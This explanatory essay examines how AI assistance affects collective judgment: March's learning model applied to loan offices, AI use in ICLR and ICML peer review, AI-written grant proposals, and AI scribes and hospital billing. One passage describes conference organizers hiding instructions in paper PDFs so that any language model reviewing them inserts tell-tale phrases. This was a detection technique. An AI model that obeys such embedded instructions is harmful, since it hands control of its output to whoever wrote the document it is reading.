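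Organizations in the simulation ended up knowing more when people learned from the code slowly. The code is usually more accurate than the average member, so people who adopt its views quickly benefit at first. But the code can improve only by learning from people who disagree with it, and when people learn fast, they come to agree with it before it has learned from them. A mix of fast and slow learners did better than a group in which everyone learned at the mix's average speed. Most of the new knowledge came from the slow learners, though the fast learners gained most from it.

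A later paper by Jo (2024), *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning*, reduces the problem to a single belief and allows an exact calculation. Suppose the lending office's guidance wrongly treats seasonal workers as bad risks, and only one officer knows better. Each month she adopts the official view with probability *p*, and the office learns from her with probability *q*. The truth is lost if she gives in during a month when the office has not learned from her. The probability that the truth wins is:

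q / (p + q − pq)

If both probabilities are 10%, the truth wins 53% of the time. If an assistant repeats the official guidance in every draft, and the chance that she adopts it rises to 50% a month, the truth wins only 18% of the time.

But an assistant could also help the office learn from its staff, for example by collecting the reasons officers give when they depart from the guidance. If *q* also rises to 50%, the truth wins 67% of the time, more often than before the office had the assistant. Where the guidance is right, learning it quickly does no harm in this model. The effect therefore depends on whether the assistant speeds up learning in both directions or only the staff's learning from the organization. McCombs School of Business' *AI* describes research by Edward Anderson on a similar theme, in which AI boosts learning within teams in the short term but can hamper learning by the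 organization.

March's simulated organization had no assistants, so applying his model to them is an inference. The closest equivalent of the code in a modern office is its stock of files, templates and guidance. If an assistant drafts new notes from old ones, the files influence each draft before an officer has formed a view. Once an officer approves a note, it becomes a source for later drafts. Ten notes that describe short repayment records as a minor concern may therefore all draw on the same source, even though each was approved separately.

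How much a small bias grows in such a loop depends on how much of it people remove each time. Suppose the assistant bases each year's valuations on last year's and adds an unjustified $1,000 to each. If officers correct half of the total error every year, the bias settles at $1,000. If they correct a fifth of it, the bias settles at $4,000. If they check only that each new figure follows from the old file, they correct none of it, and the valuations drift up by another $1,000 every year even though every draft matches its source.

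March's results also suggest a danger when the world changes. In one version of his simulation, each fact had a 2% chance of reversing in any period. The code became more accurate for a while, then less accurate until it was no better than chance, because everyone had come to agree and nobody was left to notice the changes. Replacing 10% of the staff each period with newcomers prevented this. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but some of what they knew was not already in the code.

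March noted that newcomers would help much less if their beliefs were already close to the code. A new loan officer who has worked elsewhere may notice that the office's view of seasonal workers is out of date. If she drafts with the assistant from her first day, she may learn that view before she has a chance to question it.

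## What happened when research reviewers used AI?

Reviewers' use of AI seems to have changed the average verdict at scientific conferences only slightly, if at all. But reviewers of the same paper now make the same criticisms more often than they did a year ago, so a second or third opinion adds less.

### How a conference reaches a decision

Machine learning researchers publish much of their most important work at conferences, which review full papers as journals do. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes how one of the largest, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), reviews papers. Reviewers bid for papers that interest them, and an algorithm assigns papers based on the bids, the reviewers' expertise and any conflicts of interest. Each paper usually has at least three reviewers, who each write a review, score the paper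 from 1 to 10 and state how confident they are. After the authors have replied, a more senior researcher called an area chair weighs the reviews and writes a *metareview* that recommends acceptance or rejection. The conference's senior chairs then calibrate these recommendations and make the final decisions.

According to ICLR, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews for its 2026 conference, and the chairs accepted 5,355 of 19,525 submissions. No single reviewer chose the program, so it was an organizational judgment. Each AI-assisted review also gets individual human oversight, because the reviewer is responsible for the text and an area chair reads it before deciding on the submission.

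ICLR's judgments are easier to study than most organizations'. Several reviewers score each paper, whereas a file in the lending office normally goes to one officer. ICLR also publishes the reviews of both accepted and rejected papers, and its records go back to before ChatGPT. However, there is no definitive list of which papers deserved acceptance, and the decisions were noisy even before reviewers had AI. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, cite a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, another large conference, in which whether a paper was accepted depended heavily on which reviewers it got.

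### Papers with an AI-assisted review did slightly better

Russo Latona and colleagues studied all 28,028 reviews for ICLR 2024, the first edition whose reviewers could use ChatGPT. They ran the reviews through GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, which had wrongly flagged about 1.7% of reviews from earlier years. After subtracting these false positives, they estimated that at least 15.8% of the 2024 reviews were AI-assisted. About half of the papers had at least one such review.

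The researchers then compared AI-assisted and unassisted reviews of the same paper. Scores in the assisted reviews were 0.14 points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.19. When an assisted and an unassisted review had different scores, the assisted score was higher 53.4% of the time.

To test whether these higher scores affected decisions, the researchers paired each paper that had exactly one assisted review with a paper that had none. The two papers had the same number of reviews and the same scores, except that the assisted review's score didn't have to match. For example, a paper with human scores of 5 and 6 plus an assisted review could be paired with one that had human scores of 5, 6 and any third score. Papers with an assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. For borderline papers, whose other scores averaged between 5 and 6,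 the difference was 4.9 points, with acceptance rates of 73.6% for papers with only human reviews and about 78.5% for those with an assisted review.

This design accounts for differences between papers but not between reviewers. Reviewers who use AI may be short of time, and they might have given generous scores even without it because a harsh score takes more work to justify. The detector also can't distinguish a reviewer who had AI correct the grammar from one who had it write the whole review.

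The result also does not mean that the conference accepted more papers overall. ICLR's acceptance rate was 30.5% in 2024, well within its range of 24% to 36% since 2018. If the chairs aim for a program of roughly fixed size, papers accepted because of a generous review displaced others.

Much of the generosity of AI-assisted reviews went to weak papers. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analyzed reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025, using word frequencies to estimate which ones involved AI. They set aside one human review of each paper as a rough measure of its quality. When that review gave a score of 3 or less, AI-assisted reviews scored the paper 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the remaining human reviews did. The gap shrank to almost zero for better papers.

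When Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper within each level of quality, they found that AI-assisted reviews did not significantly favor papers written with AI. The assisted reviews had seemed to favor those papers because they were more lenient toward weak papers in general, and papers written with AI were almost three times as common among the weakest submissions as among the strongest.

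Area chairs appear to have discounted some of this leniency. Human reviews agreed with the final decision 77.7% of the time, and assisted reviews 73.8%. Among papers that the set-aside reviewer scored 5, more than 90% of the assisted reviews that disagreed with the decision were favorable reviews of rejected papers.

### Area chairs use AI too

By 2025, up to 49% of ICLR's metareviews showed significant AI involvement. A paper has three or four reviewers, so the others can balance a lenient one, but it has only one metareview. Among papers in the same field whose scores had the same average and spread, Sharma and colleagues found that the odds of acceptance were about 24% higher when the metareview was AI-assisted. For a paper with a 50% chance of acceptance, that would mean a chance of about 55%.

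The AI may not have caused this difference. An area chair can decide first and then ask AI to write up the reasons, and may do so more readily for an acceptance than for a rejection that needs careful explanation.

The researchers also had OpenAI's GPT-4o write metareviews by itself, from the same reviews that the area chairs had read. It recommended accepting only 44 of 230 papers, while the conference had accepted 107. Yet area chairs who used AI were slightly more lenient than those who didn't. An organization that tested only the model before introducing it could therefore be wrong about whether its decisions would become stricter or more lenient. When GPT-4o reviewed papers by itself, it gave nearly all of them a score of 6 or 7, whatever their quality. People who review with AI do distinguish good papers from bad ones, though less sharply than people who work without it.

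### A randomized trial at ICML 2026

These studies can't fully separate the effect of AI from the habits of people who choose to use it. A trial at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) comes closer to doing so because the organizers assigned AI policies at random. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared two policies in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. One banned AI from every stage of reviewing. The other allowed reviewers to use it to understand a paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper, find strengths and weaknesses, or outline or draft the review.

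Authors could insist on the ban for their own papers, but did not for 16,877 papers in the main track. The organizers randomly assigned a tenth of these, 1,686, to the ban anyway and left the other 15,191 under the permissive policy.

In a second comparison, the organizers randomly assigned a policy to each of 1,920 reviewers who were willing to work under either one. The researchers then compared what the two groups wrote about each of 940 papers that had reviewers from both.

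| Outcome | Papers under the ban | Papers under the permissive policy | Difference between reviewers of the same paper, permissive minus ban (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | – |
| Average score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 | 0.002 (−0.067 to 0.071) |
| Reviewer's confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 | 0.004 (−0.064 to 0.072) |
| Review length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 | 199 (44 to 354) |
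| Area chair's rating of the review, from −2.5 to 2.5 | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.007 (−0.112 to 0.097) |

The policy made almost no difference to decisions. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers under the ban and 26.5% under the permissive policy, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 2.7 points lower under the permissive policy to 1.7 points higher. If the true difference were three points, like the lending office's, the trial would have had about a 75% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The results therefore make a three-point effect unlikely, but a one-point effect is still plausible.

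Scores and confidence were nearly identical too. Reviews were longer under the permissive policy, by 250 characters in the comparison of papers (95% interval 204 to 296), or about 7%. In that comparison, area chairs also rated them slightly higher, by 0.08 points (0.05 to 0.12). But the difference in ratings halved after the researchers adjusted for length and vanished when they compared reviews of the same paper. Length alone can raise ratings. In an earlier experiment that Kim, Deng and colleagues cite, evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding useful information.

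The result is somewhat hard to reconcile with the 3.1-point advantage at ICLR 2024. The researchers ran a sample of reviews through a detector called Pangram. For papers switched to the ban, it classified 59% of the reviews as human-written, compared with 37% for papers under the permissive policy. Each paper had about 3.8 reviews, so under the permissive policy roughly 0.8 more of them contained some AI text. If each of those raised the chance of acceptance by 3.1 points, the acceptance rate under the permissive policy should have been about 2.6 points higher, which is outside the trial's interval.

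This calculation is rough because the earlier estimate has a wide margin of error and the Pangram sample was small. The extra AI use was also probably mostly polishing, whereas some reviewers at ICLR 2024 may have had AI write their entire reviews. Still, the trial suggests that part of the earlier advantage came from which reviewers used AI, or from ways of using it that ICML prohibited.

### What the two policies did not separate

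The trial compared a ban on AI, which some reviewers ignored, with a policy that allowed AI within strict limits. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used AI, compared with 91.5% under the permissive policy. The survey left out reviewers whom the organizers had caught breaking the rules, so use under the ban may have been higher. The AI detector Pangram classified only about half of the reviews under the ban as human-written, though detectors often flag text that AI has only polished.

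The organizers caught few of the people who broke the ban. They hid instructions in the papers' PDFs for any language model to include two randomly chosen phrases in its output. About 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban contained both phrases. The conference rejected 497 papers submitted by reviewers it caught this way.

The policies changed reviewers' behavior. Among the randomly assigned reviewers, Pangram classified 48% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the permissive policy. Reviewers ignoring the rules therefore can't fully explain the near-zero effects. But the 13-point gap in detected AI use is much smaller than the gap between an office where everyone has an assistant and one where nobody does.

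The trial is also limited because the permissive policy let reviewers have AI explain a proof or correct the English, but still required them to decide for themselves what was wrong with the paper. In the survey, 36.5% of reviewers under this policy admitted to at least one prohibited use. For instance, 24% had used AI to brainstorm feedback or questions, and 15% to identify strengths or weaknesses. One respondent said they may sometimes have been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment." The trial can't show what would have happened if every reviewer had been free to start from an AI's list of faults, which is closer to how the officers in the lending office work.

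The experiment also can't show how AI affected area chairs. ICML gave them no specific guidance on using it, and 75 of the 160 who answered the survey had used AI in that role. Nearly half of those who described their use had used it to synthesize the reviews. Their AI use wasn't randomly assigned, so it could have affected decisions in both groups of papers.

About 84% of reviewers who used AI said they had read and verified its output very or extremely carefully, and 76% said it had improved their reviews. Area chairs' ratings of reviews of the same paper give little support for the belief that AI improved them. Each reviewer sees only their own session with the AI, so they can't easily tell whether colleagues have received the same suggestions. The trial compared scores, decisions and the quality of individual reviews, but did not measure how often two reviewers of a paper raised the same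 problem.

### Reviewers increasingly find the same problems

Baumann and colleagues used embeddings to measure how similar the texts of 75,800 ICLR 2026 reviews were. Pangram had labeled about 21% of these reviews as fully AI-generated. Reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486 if they were AI-generated and 0.467 otherwise. The difference is small, but reviewers who changed only the AI's wording may have reduced it.

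The difference was larger when the researchers had AI systems review 60 papers on their own. AI reviews of the same paper had a similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for human reviews. The AI systems also reused stock questions. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers, while even the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared in reviews of fewer than 1%.

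Two reviews can sound alike and still make different criticisms. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, therefore counted the criticisms themselves. A language model read each review and listed every distinct problem it raised, such as a missing comparison or an unjustified assumption. A separate run of the model then grouped the problems from all the reviews of a paper, treating two as the same only if one fix would answer both. If *A* and *B* are the sets of problems that two reviewers raised, their overlap is:

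overlap = (number of problems in both *A* and *B*) / (number of problems in the smaller set)

If one reviewer raises six problems, another raises eight, and they have one in common, the overlap is 1/6, or about 17%.

Average overlap at ICLR rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for the 2027 conference, whose reviews became public in November 2026.

| | ICLR 2026 | ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|
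| Average overlap between two reviews of a paper | 12.0% | 21.3% |
| Problems per review | 7.20 | 7.31 |
| Problems that two reviews share | 0.61 | 1.10 |
| Different problems in three reviews | 19.9 | 19.0 |
| New problems that a third review adds | 6.12 | 5.46 |
| Overlap when a detector flags neither review as AI-written | 10.8% | 14.5% |
| Overlap when it flags both | 14.1% | 27.5% |

More of the problems that reviewers raised duplicated another reviewer's, although reviewers did not raise fewer problems. The resulting loss of feedback was modest in absolute terms, because about three-quarters of what a third reviewer wrote in 2027 was new. Authors also lost feedback because papers had fewer reviewers, with an average of about 3.9 reviews in the 2026 data and 3.1 in the 2027 data.

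Overlap had been between 9% and 11% from 2020 to 2025, but those figures are not fully comparable with the later ones because they come from final reviews. The 2026 and 2027 data come from the discussion phase, before reviewers had finished revising. Final reviews for 2026 don't exist. A security breach exposed reviewers' identities that year, and ICLR reset the scores after reports of threats and attempted collusion. Overlap also rose at ICML, from 8.4% in 2025 to 11.6% in 2026, and slightly at NeurIPS. Among the journals Gusev studied, it rose most at those published by F1000 and PLOS.

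### Why the rise in overlap may not all be due to AI

Reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written overlapped more than unflagged reviews. Among papers with at least two of each, flagged pairs had 4.5 points more overlap on average than unflagged pairs in 2026 and 2027. Because this compares reviews of the same paper, one glaring flaw in a paper can't produce the gap by itself.

Gusev tested two other explanations for the gap. The first explanation is that the language model matches criticisms more easily when they share an AI style. Gusev had AI polish pairs of old human reviews or rewrite them from outlines, keeping their points. Polishing raised overlap by only 0.5 points and rewriting by 0.9, so style could explain just part of the gap. The second explanation is that the detector picks out people who make common criticisms with or without AI. Gusev ran the detector on reviews from before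 ChatGPT and treated the highest-scoring 45% as flagged, but those reviews did not overlap more than the rest.

Neither test establishes that AI caused the rise. Reviewers chose whether to use it, and those who did may differ from their colleagues in experience or in how much time they spent. Overlap also rose by 3.7 points between reviews that the detector did not flag, compared with 9.3 points across all pairs. The remaining 5.6 points are associated with flagged reviews, but Gusev points out that dividing the increase this way does not estimate AI's effect.

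Gusev speculates that some of the rise among unflagged reviews could come from AI use that detectors miss. A reviewer might ask an AI for a list of weaknesses and then write them up in their own words. A detector would classify the text as human-written, although the criticisms would be the same ones that another reviewer's AI suggested. This would be a serious problem for an organization, since checking for AI-written text would not reveal it.

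More ordinary explanations are also possible. ICLR changed its review form for 2027 to ask for "critical weaknesses" instead of weaknesses, which could have led reviewers to focus on the same major faults. The number of papers in the data also doubled, to more than 40,000. If many of the added papers were weak, their flaws may have been easier for everyone to spot. Even the growth in AI use is uncertain. The main detector flagged 45% of reviews in 2026 and 63% in 2027, but a second detector flagged about 17% in both years.

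The measurement also has a weakness, because a language model did the grouping and there was no human-labeled data to check it against. Three other models gave somewhat different levels of overlap, but all found a rise of at least 7.9 points on a smaller sample of papers.

The ICML trial could help establish what caused the overlap. Its organizers know which policy each reviewer had, but the public records don't include it, so Gusev could not compare the two groups. If the organizers counted shared criticisms in papers they had assigned at random, they could estimate how much the permissive policy added to the overlap.

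### Average scores can stay the same while independence falls

The two sets of findings are compatible. Suppose a paper has a serious flaw, and each of its three reviewers has a 40% chance of noticing it. If the reviewers work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.6³, or about 22%, so the area chair hears about the flaw about 78% of the time. If all three instead rely on the same AI reading of the paper, and that reading also has a 40% chance of identifying the flaw, then either all three report it or none does. The area chair therefore hears about it only 40% of the time.

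In both cases, 1.2 reviewers per paper notice the flaw on average. If each of them lowers their score by two points, the average score over many such papers is the same. The acceptance rate may not change much either, if the chairs fill a program of about the same size. But more flawed papers are accepted in place of sound ones.

Real reviewers are far from this extreme, since most of their criticisms did not overlap even in 2027. The formula for the effective number of independent judgments covers the cases in between, but using it requires knowing the correlation between reviewers' errors, which can't be calculated from the overlap of their criticisms.

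In the ICML trial, papers' average scores varied no more under the permissive policy (standard deviation 0.72) than under the ban (0.74). If reviewers' errors had become much more alike under the permissive policy, fewer of them would have canceled within each paper, and the averages should have spread out. This is indirect evidence against a large loss of independence in that trial, but AI-assisted reviewers also tend to give fewer extreme scores, which could hide a small loss.

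In the experiment by Baumann and colleagues, scores from two AI reviewers working alone had a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.15 between AI and human scores. The researchers also used the real ICLR 2026 reviews to test whether human or AI scores better predicted the conference's decisions. If one accepted and one rejected paper are picked at random, the accepted paper has the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. This doesn't prove that the human scores were more accurate, because papers typically had more human reviews to average. ICLR had also warned area chairs about reviews that two detectors flagged as entirely AI-generated, so the chairs may have given those reviews less weight.

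A single AI review can be better than a human one. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that journal editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure the researchers could construct. In the example above, suppose the AI has a 60% chance of noticing the flaw and each person still has a 40% chance. Three reviewers who all repeat the AI would report the flaw 60% of the time, less often than three independent people (78%). One AI review plus two independent people would report it 86% of the time. A conference can therefore catch more flaws by adding a good AI reviewer, but may catch fewer if all its human reviewers consult the same one.

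### Grant proposals move closer to what agencies already fund

AI may also be making the work that reviewers receive more alike. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied about 5,700 confidential research proposals to two US funding agencies, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Two large universities provided the proposals, including ones that the agencies had rejected. The researchers also analyzed 131,000 public descriptions of funded projects.

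The researchers estimated the share of AI-modified sentences in each summary from its vocabulary. To measure distinctiveness, they used embeddings to calculate how far each summary was from the projects the same agency had funded the year before, and ranked the summaries by that distance. Greater AI involvement went with less distinctive projects. Among funded projects, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI involvement went with a drop in distinctiveness of about five percentile points at the NSF and four at the NIH. The researchers compared projects by the same investigator, so the drop does not simply reflect a tendency for less original scientists to use AI.

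The change appears to be in the content, not just the wording. When Qian and colleagues had a language model rewrite summaries from 2021, the summaries' average distinctiveness hardly changed. But investigators may choose to use AI for their safer proposals, so the researchers describe the results as correlations, not effects of AI.

The same increase in a proposal's AI involvement was associated with a chance of funding about four percentage points higher at the NIH, but had no significant relationship with funding at the NSF. One possible reason for the difference is that NIH reviewers place more value on projects that are incremental and clearly feasible, but the study did not test this. Funded NIH projects with more AI involvement also produced about 5% more publications in their first year or two, without a significant increase in the number of highly cited ones.

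A small advantage for familiar ideas could build on itself. The projects the agency funds would become slightly more alike, and next year's applicants and their AI tools would use those projects as examples of what gets funded.

In July 2025, the NIH announced that it would not consider applications "substantially developed by AI" to be applicants' original work. Wilsdon and Rees call such bans "impossible to enforce" in Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’*. They would rather agencies put less weight on the written proposal and more on the research team and its record. That would reduce the advantage of polished text, but it could also favor established teams over newcomers with unfamiliar ideas.

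## What happened to hospital records and bills when AI drafted the notes?

Physicians at one large health system billed slightly more per visit after they got access to an AI scribe. Insurers have found hospitals recording more serious conditions without a matching rise in treatment, and they suspect AI is the cause. Hospitals say their patients are sicker and their records are more complete than before.

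### From a conversation to a bill

An *AI scribe* records a patient's conversation with a clinician, with consent, and uses a language model to turn the recording into a draft note. The clinician then reviews, edits and signs the draft, according to *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account of the Cleveland Clinic's scribes. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, a study at Stanford, the scribe fills in the history of the illness, the physical examination, the test results, and the assessment and plan within minutes, and a separate entry records the clinician's review. A scribe is therefore an assistant whose drafts are individually reviewed, and the clinician's signature completes each review. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) cites a survey in which every large health system had adopted AI tools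 for clinical documentation.

The note is also the evidence for the bill. When US physicians see a patient they have treated before, they bill the visit at one of five levels, coded 99211 to 99215. The level depends on how complex the medical decisions were or how much time the visit took. Suppose a patient comes in about her blood pressure and mentions that her pills make her dizzy, so the physician changes the prescription. A physician who types the note from memory that evening might leave out the dizziness and bill level 3. An AI scribe's draft would probably include it, which could justify level 4.

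Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, assigns each service a number of *relative value units* (RVUs). The number reflects the physician's work, the practice's expenses and the cost of malpractice insurance. Leaving aside regional adjustments, the payment is:

payment = RVUs × dollars per RVU

In 2025 Medicare paid about $32 per RVU. RVUs put a short consultation and a long operation on the same scale, so health systems also use them to measure how much their physicians produce.

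### The San Francisco study

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 1.2 million outpatient visits to 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) between January 2023 and April 2025. During that time, 698 of the physicians got access to one of two commercial AI scribes, and 867 did not.

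The researchers used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period:

effect = (after − before, with access) − (after − before, without access)

For example, if RVUs per visit rose by 0.06 among physicians who got a scribe and by 0.02 among the others, the estimated effect would be 0.04. Subtracting the second change from the first removes the influence of lasting differences between physicians, such as a habit of billing high, and of changes that affected everyone, such as a new billing rule. The researchers also adjusted for visit length, the patient's chronic illnesses and other factors.

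| Outcome | Difference with access to a scribe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| RVUs per visit | +0.04 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| RVUs per physician per week | +1.81 | 0.86 to 2.75 |
| Visits per physician per week | +0.80 | 0.05 to 1.56 |
| Share of claims denied by insurers | no significant difference | |

The weekly increase arose because physicians with a scribe saw more patients and also billed more for each. According to a UCSF summary, weekly RVUs rose 5.8% and weekly visits rose 2.8%. RVUs per visit therefore rose about 2.9% (1.058 / 1.028 ≈ 1.029), so each effect accounts for roughly half of the total. The share from higher billing per visit is somewhat larger when calculated from the direct estimate of 0.04 RVUs per visit. If 0.80 visits is a 2.8% increase, physicians had been seeing about 28.6 patients a week, and 28.6 × 0.04 is about 1.1 of the 1.81 RVUs. The two calculations need not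 agree exactly, since the researchers left some visits out of the per-visit analysis, such as those where a second author had contributed to the note.

The number of extra visits is uncertain. HealthDay (2026) describes a larger study of 8,581 clinicians at five academic institutions, which found 0.49 additional visits a week among those who adopted scribes. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* gives the 95% interval for that estimate as 0.17 to 0.81, which overlaps with the San Francisco estimate. An extra visit means another patient got care, but a higher bill for the same visit could reflect more care, a more complete note or an exaggerated one.

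At $32 per RVU, 0.04 RVUs is worth about $1.30. In an interview for Healthcare Innovation's *What’s the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?*, Allison Oakes of the data company Trilliant Health gives the example of a visit that used to cost $100 and now costs $130 under a higher code. If moving up one level adds $30, a health system would gain an average of $1.30 per visit by billing one visit in 23 a level higher. For a physician who sees 28.6 patients a week, that is slightly more than one visit a week, and the physician could probably defend the higher level each time.

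Over a million visits, the same 0.04 adds 40,000 RVUs, or about $1.3 million at Medicare's rate. The interval of 0.02 to 0.07 gives a range of about $650,000 to $2.3 million. With the extra visits included, Holmgren and colleagues estimate a gain of $3,044 per physician per year, which comes to about $2.1 million for the 698 physicians who got a scribe.

Billing had followed similar trends in the two groups before the scribes arrived, which makes the comparison more credible. But physicians chose whether to adopt a scribe, and those who did may have been planning to see more patients or document more carefully anyway. The study also covers only one health system.

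The study is also limited because it measured access to a scribe, not its use in each visit. In a randomized trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), physicians used their assigned scribes in only about 30–34% of visits, and roughly 15% of physicians never used them, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). If use was similar in San Francisco and the whole effect came from visits with a scribe, billing for those visits would have risen by about 0.12 RVUs per visit.

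According to UCSF's summary, the unchanged denial rate suggests that the notes met insurers' standards. A note can meet those standards and still be inaccurate, because an insurer can check whether it supports the billing code but didn't hear what the patient said. The average bill rose even though physicians had signed the notes and insurers had accepted claims as often as before.

Figures linked to vendors are much higher. The Peterson Health Technology Institute mentions a health system where revenue rose by $1,004 per provider per month, about four times the San Francisco estimate, but the figure comes from a report on the financial returns of one vendor's scribe.

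### Trilliant's six health systems

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* covers insurance claims from six large health systems between 2018 and 2024. In all six, physicians billed a growing share of visits at the top two levels. Among patients they had treated before, the share rose by 7 to 12 percentage points, in one system from 40.9% to 52.7%. It rose more among new patients, in another system from 60.5% to 80.0%.

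Trilliant did not observe which visits involved a scribe. It chose the systems because they had publicly announced that they were adopting scribes, and it had no comparison group of systems without scribes. The systems adopted them at different times, and much of the period predates their rapid spread. In an earlier analysis of physician offices, Trilliant found that the share of visits billed under code 99214 alone rose from 38.5% in 2018 to 45.0% in 2023, so some of the increase in the six systems would probably have happened without scribes.

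Billing rules also changed in 2021. Before then, a visit's billing level depended partly on how thoroughly the physician documented the patient's history and examination. The new rules emphasized decision-making or time. The change probably explains some of the increase, but the share of high-level visits kept rising between 2021 and 2024. Among returning patients, it rose in every diagnostic category. Physicians may have needed several years to adjust to the new rules, so this later rise is also weak evidence about scribes.

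Trilliant, whose main customers are hospitals and health systems, concludes that fraud is unlikely because physicians or vendors would have had to conspire across unrelated systems. It suspects that physicians used to bill too little. But notes can become exaggerated without a conspiracy. If several health systems buy scribes that tend to include every detail that could support a higher billing level, their bills will all be biased upward, even if every physician is honest.

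### The Blue Cross analyses

Insurers pay these bills, so they have the opposite interest. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association is a federation of US health insurers whose members cover more than 100 million people. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) analyzed claims from the association's member companies for patients admitted to hospital between April 2022 and March 2025.

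Insurers usually pay hospitals a set amount for each admission, based on a category called a diagnosis-related group. A secondary diagnosis, meaning a condition other than the main reason for admission, can move the patient into a more expensive category. The researchers focused on one such diagnosis, anemia caused by blood loss, in women who had given birth. They compared hospitals where this diagnosis had grown by more than 30% with the rest.

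| Share of maternity admissions | Hospitals with high growth, 2022 | Hospitals with high growth, 2025 | Other hospitals, 2022 | Other hospitals, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a diagnosis of anemia | 4.0% | 12.3% | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| With a blood transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Anemia diagnoses tripled in the high-growth hospitals, while transfusions rose by only 0.4 points. But these hospitals had started with about half the diagnosis rate of the others. Nearly half of their increase brought them up to the others' level, which would be consistent with incomplete records in 2022, and the rest took them well past it. The researchers also selected these hospitals for their growth, which makes both a low starting rate and a high final rate more likely.

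One insurer audited a hospital system where the diagnosis had risen from 2.9% of maternity admissions in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. Fewer than 20% of the audited cases met the clinical criteria. The audit is the strongest evidence that some records are wrong, but it comes from one extreme system and from an insurer with money at stake.

Wennberg and colleagues estimate that the anemia diagnoses added $22 million to spending. They compared actual costs with what insurers would have paid if the share of complex cases had stayed at its earlier level. This method counts any real increase in illness as a change in coding.

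In a newer analysis from September 2026, the association estimated that more intense billing had added $942 million to its members' inpatient costs over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023 (reported in Niasse, 2026, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*). Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of this. Among patients who had major bowel surgery, diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage rose by 55% and diagnoses of excess acid in the body by 33%. Diagnoses of anemia rose too, but transfusions did not.

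Neither analysis tracked which records AI had helped to write. Wennberg and colleagues inferred AI's role from surveys and from press releases by vendors and hospitals. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association looked at hospitals where AI use was public knowledge, according to its *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*. Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026) reports that Luke Chalker, the association's vice president for data science, told CNBC that "multiple factors contribute to coding intensity" and that AI was playing a role.

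Scribes may not be the main AI tool involved, because hospitals also use coding software that scans the whole record, including laboratory results, and proposes further diagnoses to bill. Some of this software assigns codes autonomously. If nobody checks those codes, the resulting errors are little evidence of the limits of reviewing each output.

### Were the old notes incomplete, or are the new ones inflated?

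The American Hospital Association, which represents hospitals, calls the insurers' claims "unsubstantiated." Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) argues that hospital patients are sicker because the population is aging, chronic disease is more common and simpler cases have moved out of hospitals. It also cites changes in coding rules and says that people still validate the codes. It accuses insurers of hypocrisy because some have exaggerated patients' illnesses to increase their own Medicare payments.

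Sicker patients are a poor explanation for anemia tripling in some maternity wards while barely changing in others, though they could explain a gradual rise across all hospitals. The association also points to a 5% rise between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick hospital patients are. But hospitals calculate that index from the categories they bill, so more intensive coding would raise it even if patients were no sicker.

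Vendors argue instead that their tools correct years of under-documentation, according to LaPointe (2026) in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) agree in *Policy brief* that incomplete notes are common, because busy clinicians leave out longstanding conditions and understate how complex their decisions were.

The two sides agree more about the facts in private. According to Trang (2026), the director of the Peterson Health Technology Institute said that investors, insurers and providers at a closed meeting all agreed that scribes increase coding intensity. They disagree about whether the higher codes are justified.

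The flat transfusion rate counts against the idea that patients became sicker, since sicker patients should get more treatment, but it doesn't show whether the added diagnoses were justified. If hospitals had always treated these women correctly but failed to record the anemia, better records would raise diagnoses and leave treatment unchanged, the same pattern the insurers found. Transfusion is also a narrow test, because doctors often treat milder anemia with iron. Researchers would need to check whether individual patients with the added diagnosis had blood counts, symptoms or treatment consistent with it.

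Recordings could be a more direct test. Dai and colleagues recommend random audits that compare the audio of a visit with the signed note. To find out whether physicians used to leave things out of their notes, auditors would also need recordings of visits without a scribe. They could then assign each visit a billing level from the audio alone, without knowing which visits involved AI.

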